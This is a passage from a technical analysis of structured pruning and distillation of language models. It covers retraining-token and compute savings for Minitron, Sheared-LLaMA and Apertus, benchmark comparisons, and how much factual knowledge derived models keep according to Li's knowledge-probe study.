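The counts cover distillation and Ultra's continued training, but not later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

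For gpt-oss, Nvidia made up for the missing data by using the source model, gpt-oss-120B, to generate answers to prompts from a public collection. It then used those answers to score the experts and distil the pruned model. Bercovich and colleagues found that text resembling the source model's own output, which anyone with the weights can generate, was very important for scoring experts correctly.

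## Counting the training tokens and compute saved

Nvidia's claim of up to 40 times fewer training tokens compares Minitron 8B, a pruned model, with Nemotron-3 8B, an older Nvidia model of about the same size. Nvidia trained Nemotron-3 8B from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens and retrained Minitron 8B on 94 billion after pruning. The headline figures for other derived models use different comparisons.

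| Derived model | Retraining tokens | Compared with | Its training tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | 50B | OpenLLaMA 3B v2 | 1T | 20 |
| Minitron 8B | 94B | Nemotron-3 8B | 3.8T | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B | 94B | Llama 3.1 8B | 15T | 160 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 380B | Llama 3.1 8B | 15T | 40 |

Xia and colleagues report that Sheared-LLaMA used 3 percent of the compute, or 1/32, although 50 billion tokens is 5 percent of a trillion. The lower figure is for the point in retraining when their model caught up with OpenLLaMA, which works out to about 31 billion tokens.

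The largest ratio has the weakest baseline because it compares the 4.5-billion-parameter model with its source, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than with another model of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on every test that Sreenivas and colleagues ran on both base models. Nobody knows how many tokens a 4.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch would need to match the derived one, but it may well be fewer than 15 trillion.

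### Scores beside the source and same-size models

The table below groups each derived model with its source and with models of similar size trained from scratch. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. MMLU and HellaSwag questions have four choices, so guessing scores about 25 percent. On GSM8K, Xia and colleagues showed each model eight worked examples and Nvidia showed five, so GSM8K scores are comparable only within a group.

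| Model | Origin | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | source | 2T | 46.6 | 78.6 | 53.0 | 13.7 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | derived | 50B | 26.4 | 70.8 | 41.2 | 2.4 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B v2 | from scratch | 1T | 26.9 | 67.6 | 39.0 | 2.7 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | derived | 50B | 25.7 | 60.7 | 33.5 | – |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | from scratch | 3T | 25.5 | 60.3 | 30.1 | – |
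| Nemotron-4 15B | source | 8T | 66.6 | 84.6 | 58.8 | 48.5 |
| Minitron 8B | derived | 94B | 63.8 | 80.7 | 52.6 | 51.3 |
| Nemotron-3 8B | from scratch | 3.8T | 54.7 | 78.5 | 52.8 | 24.0 |
| Minitron 4B | derived | 94B | 58.6 | 75.0 | 50.9 | 24.1 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | from scratch | 1.4T | 57.5 | 75.2 | 61 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | source | 15T | 65.3 | 81.8 | 57.9 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B (width) | derived | 94B | 60.5 | 76.1 | 55.6 | 41.2 |
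| Mistral NeMo 12B | source | not given | 69.0 | 85.2 | 65.1 | 56.4 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | derived | 380B | 69.5 | 83.0 | 64.4 | 58.5 |
| Mistral 7B | from scratch | 8T | 64.1 | 83.2 | 60.3 | 37.0 |

Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B averages 56.7 over eleven tests, compared with 55.7 for OpenLLaMA. Its lead comes from tests of common sense and reading. On MMLU it does little better than guessing, although the model it was pruned from scored 46.6. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, it scored 16.5 and OpenLLaMA scored 17.1. The 3 percent figure therefore holds for an average that gives little weight to factual knowledge.

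Minitron 8B scored 9 points higher than Nemotron-3 8B on MMLU and 27 points higher on GSM8K. Pruning can't explain the whole gap, because the two models were trained on different data. Nvidia retrained Minitron 8B on the newer data it had collected for Nemotron-4, and on GSM8K the model even scored higher than the one it was pruned from. A fairer comparison would be with an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on the Nemotron-4 data, but Nvidia didn't include one.

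The ratio depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 has about as many parameters as Minitron 4B, excluding the vocabulary tables. It scores within about a point of Minitron 4B on MMLU and far higher on GSM8K. Microsoft trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as Nvidia used for retraining. Muralidharan and colleagues describe models like Phi-2 as specialised and good at only some tasks. That may be fair, but then the ratio also depends on which tasks are compared.

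Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B has the best results in the table. It matched its 12-billion-parameter source on MMLU and beat Llama 3.1 8B on all four tests. It also had four times as many retraining tokens as the other Minitron models, and pruning removed only about a third of the source's parameters.

Xia and colleagues ran one small experiment that mostly removes the problem of different data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained all its Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens of a public dataset called the Pile. Xia and colleagues cut the 410-million-parameter Pythia to 160 million parameters and retrained it on the Pile. After 10 billion tokens it averaged 43.5 percent, about the same as the 43.6 percent of EleutherAI's own 160-million-parameter model, and after 33 billion it reached 45.8 percent. The pruned model therefore matched EleutherAI's with about one-thirtieth as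 many retraining tokens, in line with the headline claims. But the models are tiny, and Xia and colleagues call the results very preliminary.

### From tokens to operations

A retraining token takes more compute than an ordinary one when a teacher also processes it. The usual rules for estimating compute give the following totals for the width-pruned Llama 3.1. The last column divides the compute needed to train a 4.5-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about 4.1 × 10²³ operations, by the running total.

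| Step | Calculation | Operations | Running total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the student | 6 × 4.5B × 94B | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 160× |
| Run the teacher | 2 × 8B × 94B | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 100× |
| Correct the teacher | 6 × 8B × 100B | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 8.8 × 10²¹ | 46× |

Teacher correction takes the most compute. If the narrow and shallow versions of the model share one corrected teacher, half of that compute counts toward each, and the saving rises to about 63 times. These figures count every parameter, including the vocabulary tables. Leaving the tables out gives 7.6 × 10²¹ operations against 3.3 × 10²³, a saving of 44 times, so including them makes little difference.

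Counting the same way roughly halves the other Nvidia ratios. Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B took about 3.6 × 10²² operations, including teacher correction. Training an 8.4-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 21 times as many. Minitron 8B needed no teacher correction because Nvidia had the original data. Counting the compute used to run its 15-billion-parameter teacher lowers the saving from 40 times to 25, and adding the retraining of the 15 candidate shapes in the search lowers it to about 19.

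Sheared-LLaMA had no teacher, so its ratio of 20 needs almost no adjustment. At the speeds Xia and colleagues report, learning the pruning masks took about 60 GPU-hours, and retraining the 2.7-billion-parameter model took about 2,900.

Savings of this size determine who can afford to make such a model. An H100 that sustains 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the whole procedure for Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, including teacher correction, would take about 6,100 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on the 256 GPUs that Nvidia used. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $18,000. Training a model of the same shape from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would cost over $800,000. Neither figure includes staff, failed runs or data collection.

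*Bielik-Minitron-7B* is the closest thing to an outside test of Nvidia's figures. The Bielik team cut its Polish model from 11.04 to 7.35 billion parameters and reports keeping about 90 percent of the original's performance using under 3 percent of the original training compute. This is good evidence that the recipe works on a model Nvidia didn't design and in a language its own experiments didn't cover. The test is only partly independent, because the team worked with Nvidia, used its software and cloud service, and has an Nvidia employee among its authors. The team also removed only a third of the parameters, while Nvidia removed 44 percent from Llama 3.1 8B and 73 percent from Nemotron-4 15B.

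### What a whole family costs

For a company that trains its own large model, the saving is much smaller. Muralidharan and colleagues worked it out for a family of three models with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters. One training step costs 4.4, 2.5 and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations respectively. If the company trains all three from scratch for the same number of steps, the cost per step is

4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 8.1

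in units of 10¹⁷ operations. If it trains only the largest and derives the others with 40 times fewer tokens, the cost is

4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40 = 4.49

and 8.1 / 4.49 gives the advertised saving of 1.8 times. The factor of 40 barely affects this result. Even if the two smaller models cost nothing, the saving would be only 8.1 / 4.4 = 1.84, because the company still has to pay for the largest one.

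That calculation omits the teacher's forward passes and the search for a good shape. The table includes them, along with the teacher correction that a developer without the original data might need. The right-hand column excludes the compute used to train the 15-billion-parameter model, since a developer who downloaded that model would not have to train it.

| Costs counted | Saving on all three models | Saving on the two smaller models |
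|---|---|---|
| Training the students | 1.80× | 40× |
| + running the teacher | 1.77× | 22× |
| + searching for a shape | 1.75× | 17× |
| + correcting the teacher on 100B tokens | 1.71× | 11× |

The extra compute makes almost no difference to the company that trained the source model, but it cuts the downloader's saving to elevenfold, about a quarter of the advertised figure. That saving is still large, and it would be larger if the downloader skipped the search and copied a shape that had already worked, as Nvidia did for Llama 3.1.

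By the same rules, Meta used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train the source model, Llama 3.1 8B. That is about 80 times what Nvidia used to derive the smaller model, and nearly twice what it would take to train a 4.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same amount of text. Anyone who wanted only the small model and had no source model to start from would do better to train it directly.

Xia and colleagues answer this objection by comparing their 1.3-billion-parameter model with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. Their model had a slightly higher average score, 51.0 percent against 50.0, and used fewer tokens in total, even counting the 2 trillion Meta used to train Llama 2. They take this as strong evidence that pruning may be inherently more efficient. Tokens are the wrong unit for that argument, because each one takes about six times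 as much compute to process in a 7-billion-parameter model as in TinyLlama. Training Llama 2 7B took about 8 × 10²² operations and training TinyLlama took about 2 × 10²², so the pruned model's full history required about four times as much compute.

Someone who downloads released weights doesn't have to repeat the source model's training. The compute used for that training matters when judging whether pruning is efficient overall, but it doesn't limit who can make a derived model.

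### Starting weights at equal compute

Muralidharan and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the inherited weights from that of distillation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter architecture in several ways and gave the models trained without distillation more tokens to make up for the compute used to run the teacher.

| Starting weights | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
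| Random | ordinary | 150B | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random | ordinary | 400B | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Pruned from 15B | ordinary | 150B | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from 15B | distilled | 100B | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B | distilled | 100B | 52.0 | 42.5 |

On HellaSwag, nearly all of the gain came from the inherited weights rather than from distillation. On MMLU, the inherited weights gave no measurable benefit until distillation was added, and then the score rose by 13 points. One possible explanation, which the experiment can't confirm, is that the pruned model still held much of the knowledge but had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and that distillation restored this ability faster than training on ordinary text could.

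The compute budgets were not quite equal. By the rules of thumb, a distilled token here takes 2.2 times as much compute as an ordinary one, because the teacher is much larger than the student. The random model was trained on 150 billion tokens but needed about 220 billion to match the distilled run. This does not change the outcome of the comparison, because the 400-billion-token run used almost twice the compute of the distilled run and still scored 26.2 on MMLU, barely above chance.

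The last row needs a different correction because its 100 billion tokens don't include the retraining of Minitron 8B, the model it started from. Counting that retraining would more than double the compute. Pruning in two steps is a good use of compute for a developer who wants both sizes anyway, but much less clearly so for one who wants only the smaller.

The choice of data probably matters as much as either factor. The released Minitron 4B scored 58.6 on MMLU after a similar number of tokens, 16 points higher than the best model in this experiment. Nvidia added its cleaner, late-stage text for the released models, while the experiment used only the general mixture.

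Another option, which the experiment leaves out, is to download an existing small model and train it further. Xia and colleagues tried this with INCITE-Base-3B, whose shape they had copied for their pruned model. INCITE started ahead but soon levelled off, and the pruned model overtook it. They concede that their learning rate for INCITE may have been a poor choice, and warn that a small model may be the better starting point when it is already competitive with the source. That caveat has grown more important since 2023, because developers now release small models trained on far more text. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 800 billion for INCITE.

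### Predicting how much retraining a cut requires

If a developer could predict the loss after retraining, there would be no need to guess a token budget. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P2 Law*, looked for such a formula by pruning six Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They removed between 15 and 35 percent of each, retrained the results on 0.5 or 1 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the losses:

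loss = L₀ + (1/ρ)^γ × (1/N₀)^δ × (N_C / N₀^α + D_C / D^β + E)

L₀ is the source model's loss, N₀ its number of parameters, ρ the fraction removed and D the number of retraining tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants. Everything after L₀ is the increase in loss that remains after retraining. The expression in the last brackets follows the Chinchilla scaling law for training from scratch, and the two factors in front adjust it for the fraction removed and the source model's size.

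For Llama 3 models with layers removed, γ was −1.08, so doubling the fraction removed multiplies the remaining damage by about 2.1. Only the term with D shrinks as retraining continues, and because β was 0.23, halving that term takes about 20 times as many tokens. Chen and colleagues also found that smaller source models recovered faster than larger ones at similar pruning rates.

The formula explained 97 to 98 percent of the variation in loss for depth-pruned models, and 99 percent for width-pruned Qwen models. For width-pruned Llama models, it did worse than predicting the average loss. The poor fit came from Llama 3.1 8B, which lost more from width pruning than from depth pruning, the reverse of Nvidia's result. Chen and colleagues suspect that the importance scores of its channels are too similar to identify which ones are expendable. Two differences in method may also have contributed.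 Their width pruning removed only channels, while Nvidia also removed neurons, and they trained on 1 billion tokens, while Nvidia trained on 94 billion.

The equation is more useful for deciding when to stop a run than for planning one. When Chen and colleagues fitted it to the first 80 percent of a run, it predicted the rest well. When they fitted it to small depth-pruned models and applied it to a larger one, the predicted loss was badly off, although the slope of the curve was roughly right. The equation is also unreliable far beyond a billion tokens. In the fit for width-pruned Qwen models, both terms that don't depend on D are negative, so the equation predicts that, with enough tokens, the pruned model will become better than its source.

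### Why newer sources may recover more slowly

The amount of text behind the source model probably matters as well. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, estimated how many tokens three Llama models would need to recover completely from a cut that sets two of every four weights to zero. (Nvidia's GPUs can skip zeros in this regular pattern.) They retrained each model for several different lengths, fitted the curve

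loss = A + B / D^0.2849

and extended it until it reached the original model's loss. The first and last columns of figures below follow from the sizes and token counts that Meta published.

| Source model | Training tokens per parameter | Estimated tokens for full recovery | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 150 | 56B | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 290 | 95B | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,900 | 1,211B | 8.1% |

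By these estimates, full recovery takes 36 times fewer tokens than the original training for Llama 2 13B but only 12 times fewer for Llama 3 8B. A plausible reason is that longer training stores more information in each parameter, leaving fewer parameters that can be removed without much loss. Xia and colleagues use a similar idea in a thought experiment, in which 2 trillion tokens of information are spread evenly over 7 billion parameters and removing one parameter loses about 285 tokens' worth. They stress that an even spread is unrealistic and that pruning is designed to exploit the differences between parameters.

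The figure for Llama 3 is a long extrapolation, since Huang and colleagues retrained that model on at most 40 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the estimate. Zeroing individual weights also does different damage from removing whole channels or layers, so these numbers are unsuitable for estimating how many tokens structured pruning needs. The pattern is based on only three models and could have another cause, such as the change in Meta's training data between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

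Task scores recovered much sooner than loss. After 40 billion tokens, the sparse Llama 3 8B averaged 59.4 percent on seven tests of reading and common sense, compared with 59.7 for the original. The gap was wider on tests that depend on stored facts. The sparse model scored 62.2 percent on MMLU against the original's 65.4, and 65.8 on TriviaQA against 71.7. A developer who needs only good general behaviour can stop training early, but recovering all of the source model's knowledge may take far more text than the headline ratios imply.

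Starting from a heavily trained model still helps. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on twice as many tokens as the first LLaMA 7B. When Xia and colleagues pruned both to 1.3 billion parameters, the model derived from Llama 2 did consistently but only slightly better.

### Runs of a trillion tokens and more

Developers who want the best possible small model have used far more than 94 billion tokens. Nvidia used about 480 billion for the base version of Nemotron Nano 2. According to Meta's model card, the company pruned Llama 3.1 to make Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, trained them on up to 9 trillion tokens, and used the logits of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as training targets.

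Training on nine trillion tokens instead of Llama 3.1's 15 trillion is less than a twofold saving, and the compute saving may be even smaller. If the 70-billion-parameter teacher had processed every token, running it would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than it took to train Llama 3.1 8B. Meta presumably kept going because the models kept improving, and a long training run is easier to justify for a model meant for huge numbers of phones. Meta's choice doesn't contradict Nvidia's results, but it suggests that models trained on 94 billion tokens could still improve a good deal with more training.

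Apertus, an open Swiss model, provides a better-documented case. Panferov and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version as the teacher for three students with about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. They describe no pruning step, so the students apparently started with random weights and learned only from the text and Apertus's predicted probabilities. The loss was weighted 90 percent toward matching the teacher's probabilities and 10 percent toward predicting the actual next token.

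The project ran the teacher once instead of three times and saved its 256 most likely tokens at every position for all three students to use. The compressed files took up about 1.5 petabytes, and generating them used roughly a third of the project's compute.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations reported |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of Apertus 8B | 15T | 37 × 10²² |
| Saving the teacher's probabilities | 1.7T | 1.4 × 10²² |
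| Training the 0.5B student | 1.7T | 0.2 × 10²² |
| Training the 1.5B student | 1.7T | 0.8 × 10²² |
| Training the 4B student | 1.7T | 2.0 × 10²² |

The last four rows add up to 4.4 × 10²², or 12 percent of the compute used to train the original model. The paper's text gives a total of 2.4 × 10²², which doesn't match its own table. All the reported counts are about half of what the usual rules give, but this doesn't affect the ratios between them. Training the same three students from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about six times as much compute as the distillation project did. If Panferov and colleagues had run the teacher separately for each student, the saving would have been less than fourfold.

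The 4-billion-parameter student averaged 61.5 percent on six tests, compared with 65.0 for its teacher, 62.1 for Qwen3-4B and 60.9 for SmolLM3-3B, which was trained on 11 trillion tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 56.7 percent, ahead of EuroLLM-1.7B (54.0 percent, 4 trillion tokens) but behind SmolLM2-1.7B (58.0 percent, 11 trillion tokens). Competitive small models can therefore be trained with several times fewer tokens and no inherited weights. Some of this result is due to the data, since the students were trained only on text from the last and most carefully filtered phase of Apertus training. There is no comparison model trained on that text without a teacher, so we can't tell how much.

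It is not yet known whether pruned starting weights still help at such budgets. At 50 billion tokens, they improved the narrow model that Xu and colleagues tested by more than 6 points on average. Muralidharan and colleagues' table gives a hint of what happens with more training. Their randomly initialized model gained 2 points on HellaSwag between 150 and 400 billion tokens. If it had kept gaining at the same rate for each doubling, it would have matched the pruned model's 150-billion-token score at about 1.4 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many. However, this estimate extrapolates from only two measurements, and the pruned model would also have kept improving with more training.

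The advantage very likely shrinks with longer training. A head start worth a fixed number of tokens matters less as the total grows, and Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training eventually catches up with distillation. But neither Xu's comparison nor Nvidia's goes beyond 400 billion tokens, so inherited weights could stop mattering at one trillion tokens or at ten trillion. The advantage is clearest at 50 to 100 billion tokens, an amount of training that a small company or a university group can manage. With that much text, Nvidia's pruned and distilled model scored above chance on MMLU, while its randomly initialized model still scored at chance level.

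## Measuring how much factual knowledge the smaller model keeps

Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Super roughly matched its source, Llama 3.3 70B, on graduate-level science and maths. It did much worse than Llama 3.3 on obscure facts, such as the year a small state park opened. On one set of such questions, Super answered 36 percent correctly, compared with 71 percent for Llama 3.3. General benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how many facts a derived model has kept.

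Smaller models nearly always store less factual knowledge than larger ones. Judging whether pruning removed an unusual amount therefore requires a size baseline, which is the score expected of a model with a given number of parameters.

### Bits per parameter

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit is enough to identify the right answer out of two equally likely ones, and nine bits are enough for 512. If a university could plausibly have opened in any of about 500 years, storing the actual year takes about nine bits.

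*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites two estimates of how much a language model can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter using synthetic facts, and John Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. These figures give the following limits for Llama 3.1 8B and Nvidia's 4.5-billion-parameter derivative.

| Model | At 2 bits per parameter | At 3.6 bits per parameter |
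|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 GB | 3.6 GB |
| Derived 4.5B | 1.1 GB | 2.0 GB |

On either estimate, the derived model has 56 percent of its source's capacity. If the source was full, the smaller model must lose at least 44 percent of what the source stored, but if the source was only half full, the smaller model has room for everything. Llama 3.1 8B is probably closer to full, given its 15 trillion training tokens, but neither estimate is enough to confirm this.

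Real models also seem to store facts much less efficiently than these limits allow. Lu and colleagues, cited by Li, estimate that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Capacity estimates therefore give an upper limit on what a derived model can know, but predicting its test score requires measuring real models.

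### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li wrote 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning, and used six landmark models of increasing size to sort them into seven tiers of 200. A question belongs to tier 3, for instance, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't.

| Tier | Landmark that defines it | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
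| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | When did Hunan Normal University open? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | When did Lawrence Heritage State Park open? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | When did settlers found Eliot, Maine? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | When did the Museu da Misericórdia open? |
| 7 | none | Which country is Tadekho Hill in? |

About a quarter of the questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with the person's work. Another language model grades the answers, and a model's score is the average of its accuracy in the seven tiers. Li tested 201 models and fitted a line to 93 open ones, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

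expected score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in model size adds 15.9 percentage points to the score. The fitted line explains 91 percent of the variation among the 93 models (R² = 0.910). It predicts 38.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 39.2 percent.

The slope depends heavily on the choice of landmarks. Each tier is worth a seventh of the score, or 14.3 points. Moving from the first landmark's level to the fifth's adds four tiers, or 57 points, for a roughly 2,000-fold increase in model size. That is about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the fitted slope of 15.9. The slope therefore can't be carried over to another test, such as WMDP. How closely models from 19 developers follow the line is more informative than the slope.

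For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict factual knowledge scores better than active parameters do (R-squared of 0.67 against 0.41), so removing experts should make a model lose some facts. Based on this relationship, cutting gpt-oss from 120 to 88 billion parameters should lower its score by about 2 points.

### Facts and reasoning over time

A baseline for size would go out of date quickly if newer small models knew more than older ones of the same size. Li tested whether they do, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, the score rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The score would have risen by 1.29 points a month if knowledge had followed the Densing Law, an earlier finding that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months.

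At a fixed size, the models in Li's comparison improved at reasoning, gaining about 2 points a month on the science test GPQA Diamond and 0.58 on MMLU. They gained only 0.03 on SimpleQA, another test of plain facts. Li's explanation is that better training can produce a more compact method for solving many problems but can't compress a fact such as a founding year.

MMLU is a risky test of retained knowledge because models of the same size score about 7 points higher on it if released a year later. That gap equals most of Minitron 8B's lead over the older Nvidia model in its headline comparison.

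Li's factual score is safer in this respect, though the evidence doesn't rule out a slow drift. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drift is −0.04 to 0.33 points a month. The upper end would be about 4 points a year, as large as the expected effect of cutting an 8-billion-parameter model to 4.5 billion.

### Criticism and revision

Two outside readers, who write as Sturb and LawrenceC, checked an earlier version of the paper and found that its scoring didn't match its description. In that version, a model lost a point for a wrong answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guessed badly could get a negative average on a hard tier. The paper said these negative averages counted in full, but the program replaced them with zero.

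Li later estimated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 4.9 trillion parameters with the replacement and 1.5 trillion without it. Li credits the two critics and dropped the penalty altogether, so no score can be negative. The revision also excludes 89 ambiguous questions, such as those about researchers who share a name. Removing them raised the R-squared from 0.900 to 0.910.

Dropping the penalty created a different problem, because the score now counts lucky guesses as knowledge and cautious refusals as ignorance. SmolLM2-360M, a tiny model that almost always gives an answer, scored 18 percent on tier 7, while GPT-5.5 scored 20 percent. It isn't plausible that the two models store nearly the same number of extremely obscure facts.

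The revised paper still contains some errors. In the text, the score of Nemotron-70B, a fine-tuned Llama, implies 490 billion parameters, but the results table gives 86 billion. The table must be right, since 86 billion follows from the model's listed score. The table also lists gpt-oss-120B as a dense model, although it is a mixture of experts. Li reports that an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under spoken direction, which may have contributed to these errors.

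The line is also an imperfect baseline for a study of pruning. The 93 models include fine-tuned ones such as Nemotron-70B, while a strict size baseline would use only models trained from scratch. Li also left out models that refused far too often or that later training had damaged, and anyone testing a new derived model can't know beforehand whether it will have one of these problems. In the set of 100 dated models, size alone explains 81 percent of the variation, which leaves about twice as much unexplained as in the set of 93.

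### From 8 billion to 4.5 billion

Llama 3.1 8B has 1.78 times as many parameters as Nvidia's width-pruned derivative. The line gives the expected loss:

15.9 × log₁₀(1.78) = 4.0 points

Li's 90 percent prediction band covers a factor of 3.2 in size in either direction. In points, that is

15.9 × log₁₀(3.2) = 8.0 points

The line predicts 34.6 percent for a model with 4.5 billion parameters, so the band runs from about 27 to 43 percent. A derived model that had kept every fact in Llama 3.1 8B would also score 39.2 percent, which is well inside the band. To score above the band, the derived model would have to match an ordinary model with 14 billion parameters and so outscore Llama 3.1 8B itself.

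Another scoring rule wouldn't solve this. The narrowest band among the penalties Li tried still covered a factor of 2.6, and the models here differ in size by a factor of only 1.78.

Adding more questions wouldn't narrow the 8-point band much either. Each tier already has nearly 190 usable questions, and a new set of similar questions would typically change Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 0.8 points, so most of the band reflects real differences between models. The models in Li's table with 7 to 9 billion parameters score between 34 and 46 percent. Even Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in the same year, differ by 4.6 points, more than the total expected effect of the cut.

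Retention is easier to judge when pruning removes more of the source model. If the source is more than 3.2 times the size of the derived model and is itself near the line, a derived model that kept all of the source's factual knowledge would fall outside the band. Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made from a 15-billion-parameter model, would meet the size requirement. Most of Nvidia's later models wouldn't, because pruning removed half or less of the source's parameters.

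### Derived models in the results

Li's results include four models that are clearly derived. None of them scored above the line.

| Derived model | Expected for its size | Score | Deviation | Its source's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7 | 23.6 | −2.1 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.3 | 31.8 | −0.5 | 39.2 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 39.3 | 34.0 | −5.3 | not tested |
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 51.1 | 46.1 | −5.0 | 56.8 |

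All four deviations are within the 8-point band, so none shows that a derived model has unusually little factual knowledge for its size. But Llama 3.2 1B's score does show that it didn't keep almost all of its source's knowledge. It has less than a sixth of its source's parameters and scored 15.6 points lower, compared with the 12.9-point drop predicted from size alone. A short retraining run can't explain the drop, because Meta trained the model on up to 9 trillion tokens after pruning.

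Refusals probably account for much of Nemotron Nano's low score. On tier 4 it answered 9 percent of the questions correctly and 15 percent incorrectly, and it declined the rest. It may store some of the facts it declined to give.

For Super, refusals are a much weaker explanation. On tier 4, Super declined about 17 percent of the questions and Llama 3.3 about 15 percent, but Super answered 47 percent incorrectly and Llama 3.3 only 14 percent. The next table compares both pairs tier by tier.

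| Tier | Llama 3.3 70B | Super 49B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| 2 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 88 |
| 3 | 84 | 69 | 51 | 31 |
| 4 | 71 | 36 | 26 | 7 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both derived models kept nearly all of the most common facts. The largest losses in points were in the tiers where the source model had a fair share of the facts but not all of them. Super lost half of the facts its source had in tier 4 and most of the few it had in tier 6. Its overall score dropped 10.7 points, compared with the drop of about 2.5 points predicted from the difference in size.

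Pruning may not have caused all of that. Li tested Super only with its reasoning mode on, and across the 30 models Li tested both ways, turning reasoning on changed the score by between −11 and +17 points. Nvidia also trained Super extensively on maths, code and reasoning after pruning, which could have displaced some facts.

Rare facts seldom appear in the retraining text, so they may also return more slowly than the maths skills that a short distillation run restored in Nemotron-H. Nvidia's 94 billion retraining tokens are 0.6 percent of Llama 3.1's original 15 trillion. A fact that appeared 100 times in the original text would appear less than once, on average, in a sample of that size. Unless the fact survived in the copied weights, the student can learn it only if some passage leads the teacher to predict it.

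Li's analysis of models' factual knowledge fits this account. Recognition of a fact depends more on how often text states it than on how famous its subject is. For the best-known places and institutions in the test, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent.

### Whether the rare facts are the source's own

A derived model could have an average score and still hold an unusual share of its source's rare facts. Li compared pairs of models by which questions each got right in tiers 5 and 6. Super and Llama 3.3 70B both correctly answered 15 percent of the questions that at least one of them got right. Given the two models' scores, this means that Llama 3.3 correctly answered only about two fifths of the rare-fact questions that Super got right.

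The overlap was 2.1 times that expected by chance. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3 70B overlap to the same degree, although different companies trained them. Nemotron-70B, which Nvidia fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B without pruning, shares 81 percent with its source on the first measure. Pruning and retraining therefore seem to have changed Super's set of rare facts far more than fine-tuning changed Nemotron-70B's.

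The comparison covers few correct answers. Llama 3.3 also declined about 60 percent of the tier 5 questions, so Super may have answered some that Llama 3.3 could have answered but didn't. Still, the result does not support the idea that a pruned model keeps a hidden reserve of its source's rarest knowledge.

The one possible exception is Mistral's Ministral. In Li's table, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral scored 45.9 percent, about 7 points above the line, and the 3-billion-parameter one was about 5 points above it. Mistral has released two generations in these sizes and pruned only the newer one from Mistral Small 3.1, but the table doesn't specify which generation Li tested. The 8-billion-parameter model also guesses freely, giving wrong answers to more than 80 percent of the questions in the three hardest tiers. It scored 14 percent on tier 7, where a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small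 scored 1 percent, and this accounts for about 2 of its 7 points above the line.

### Recall of scholarly references

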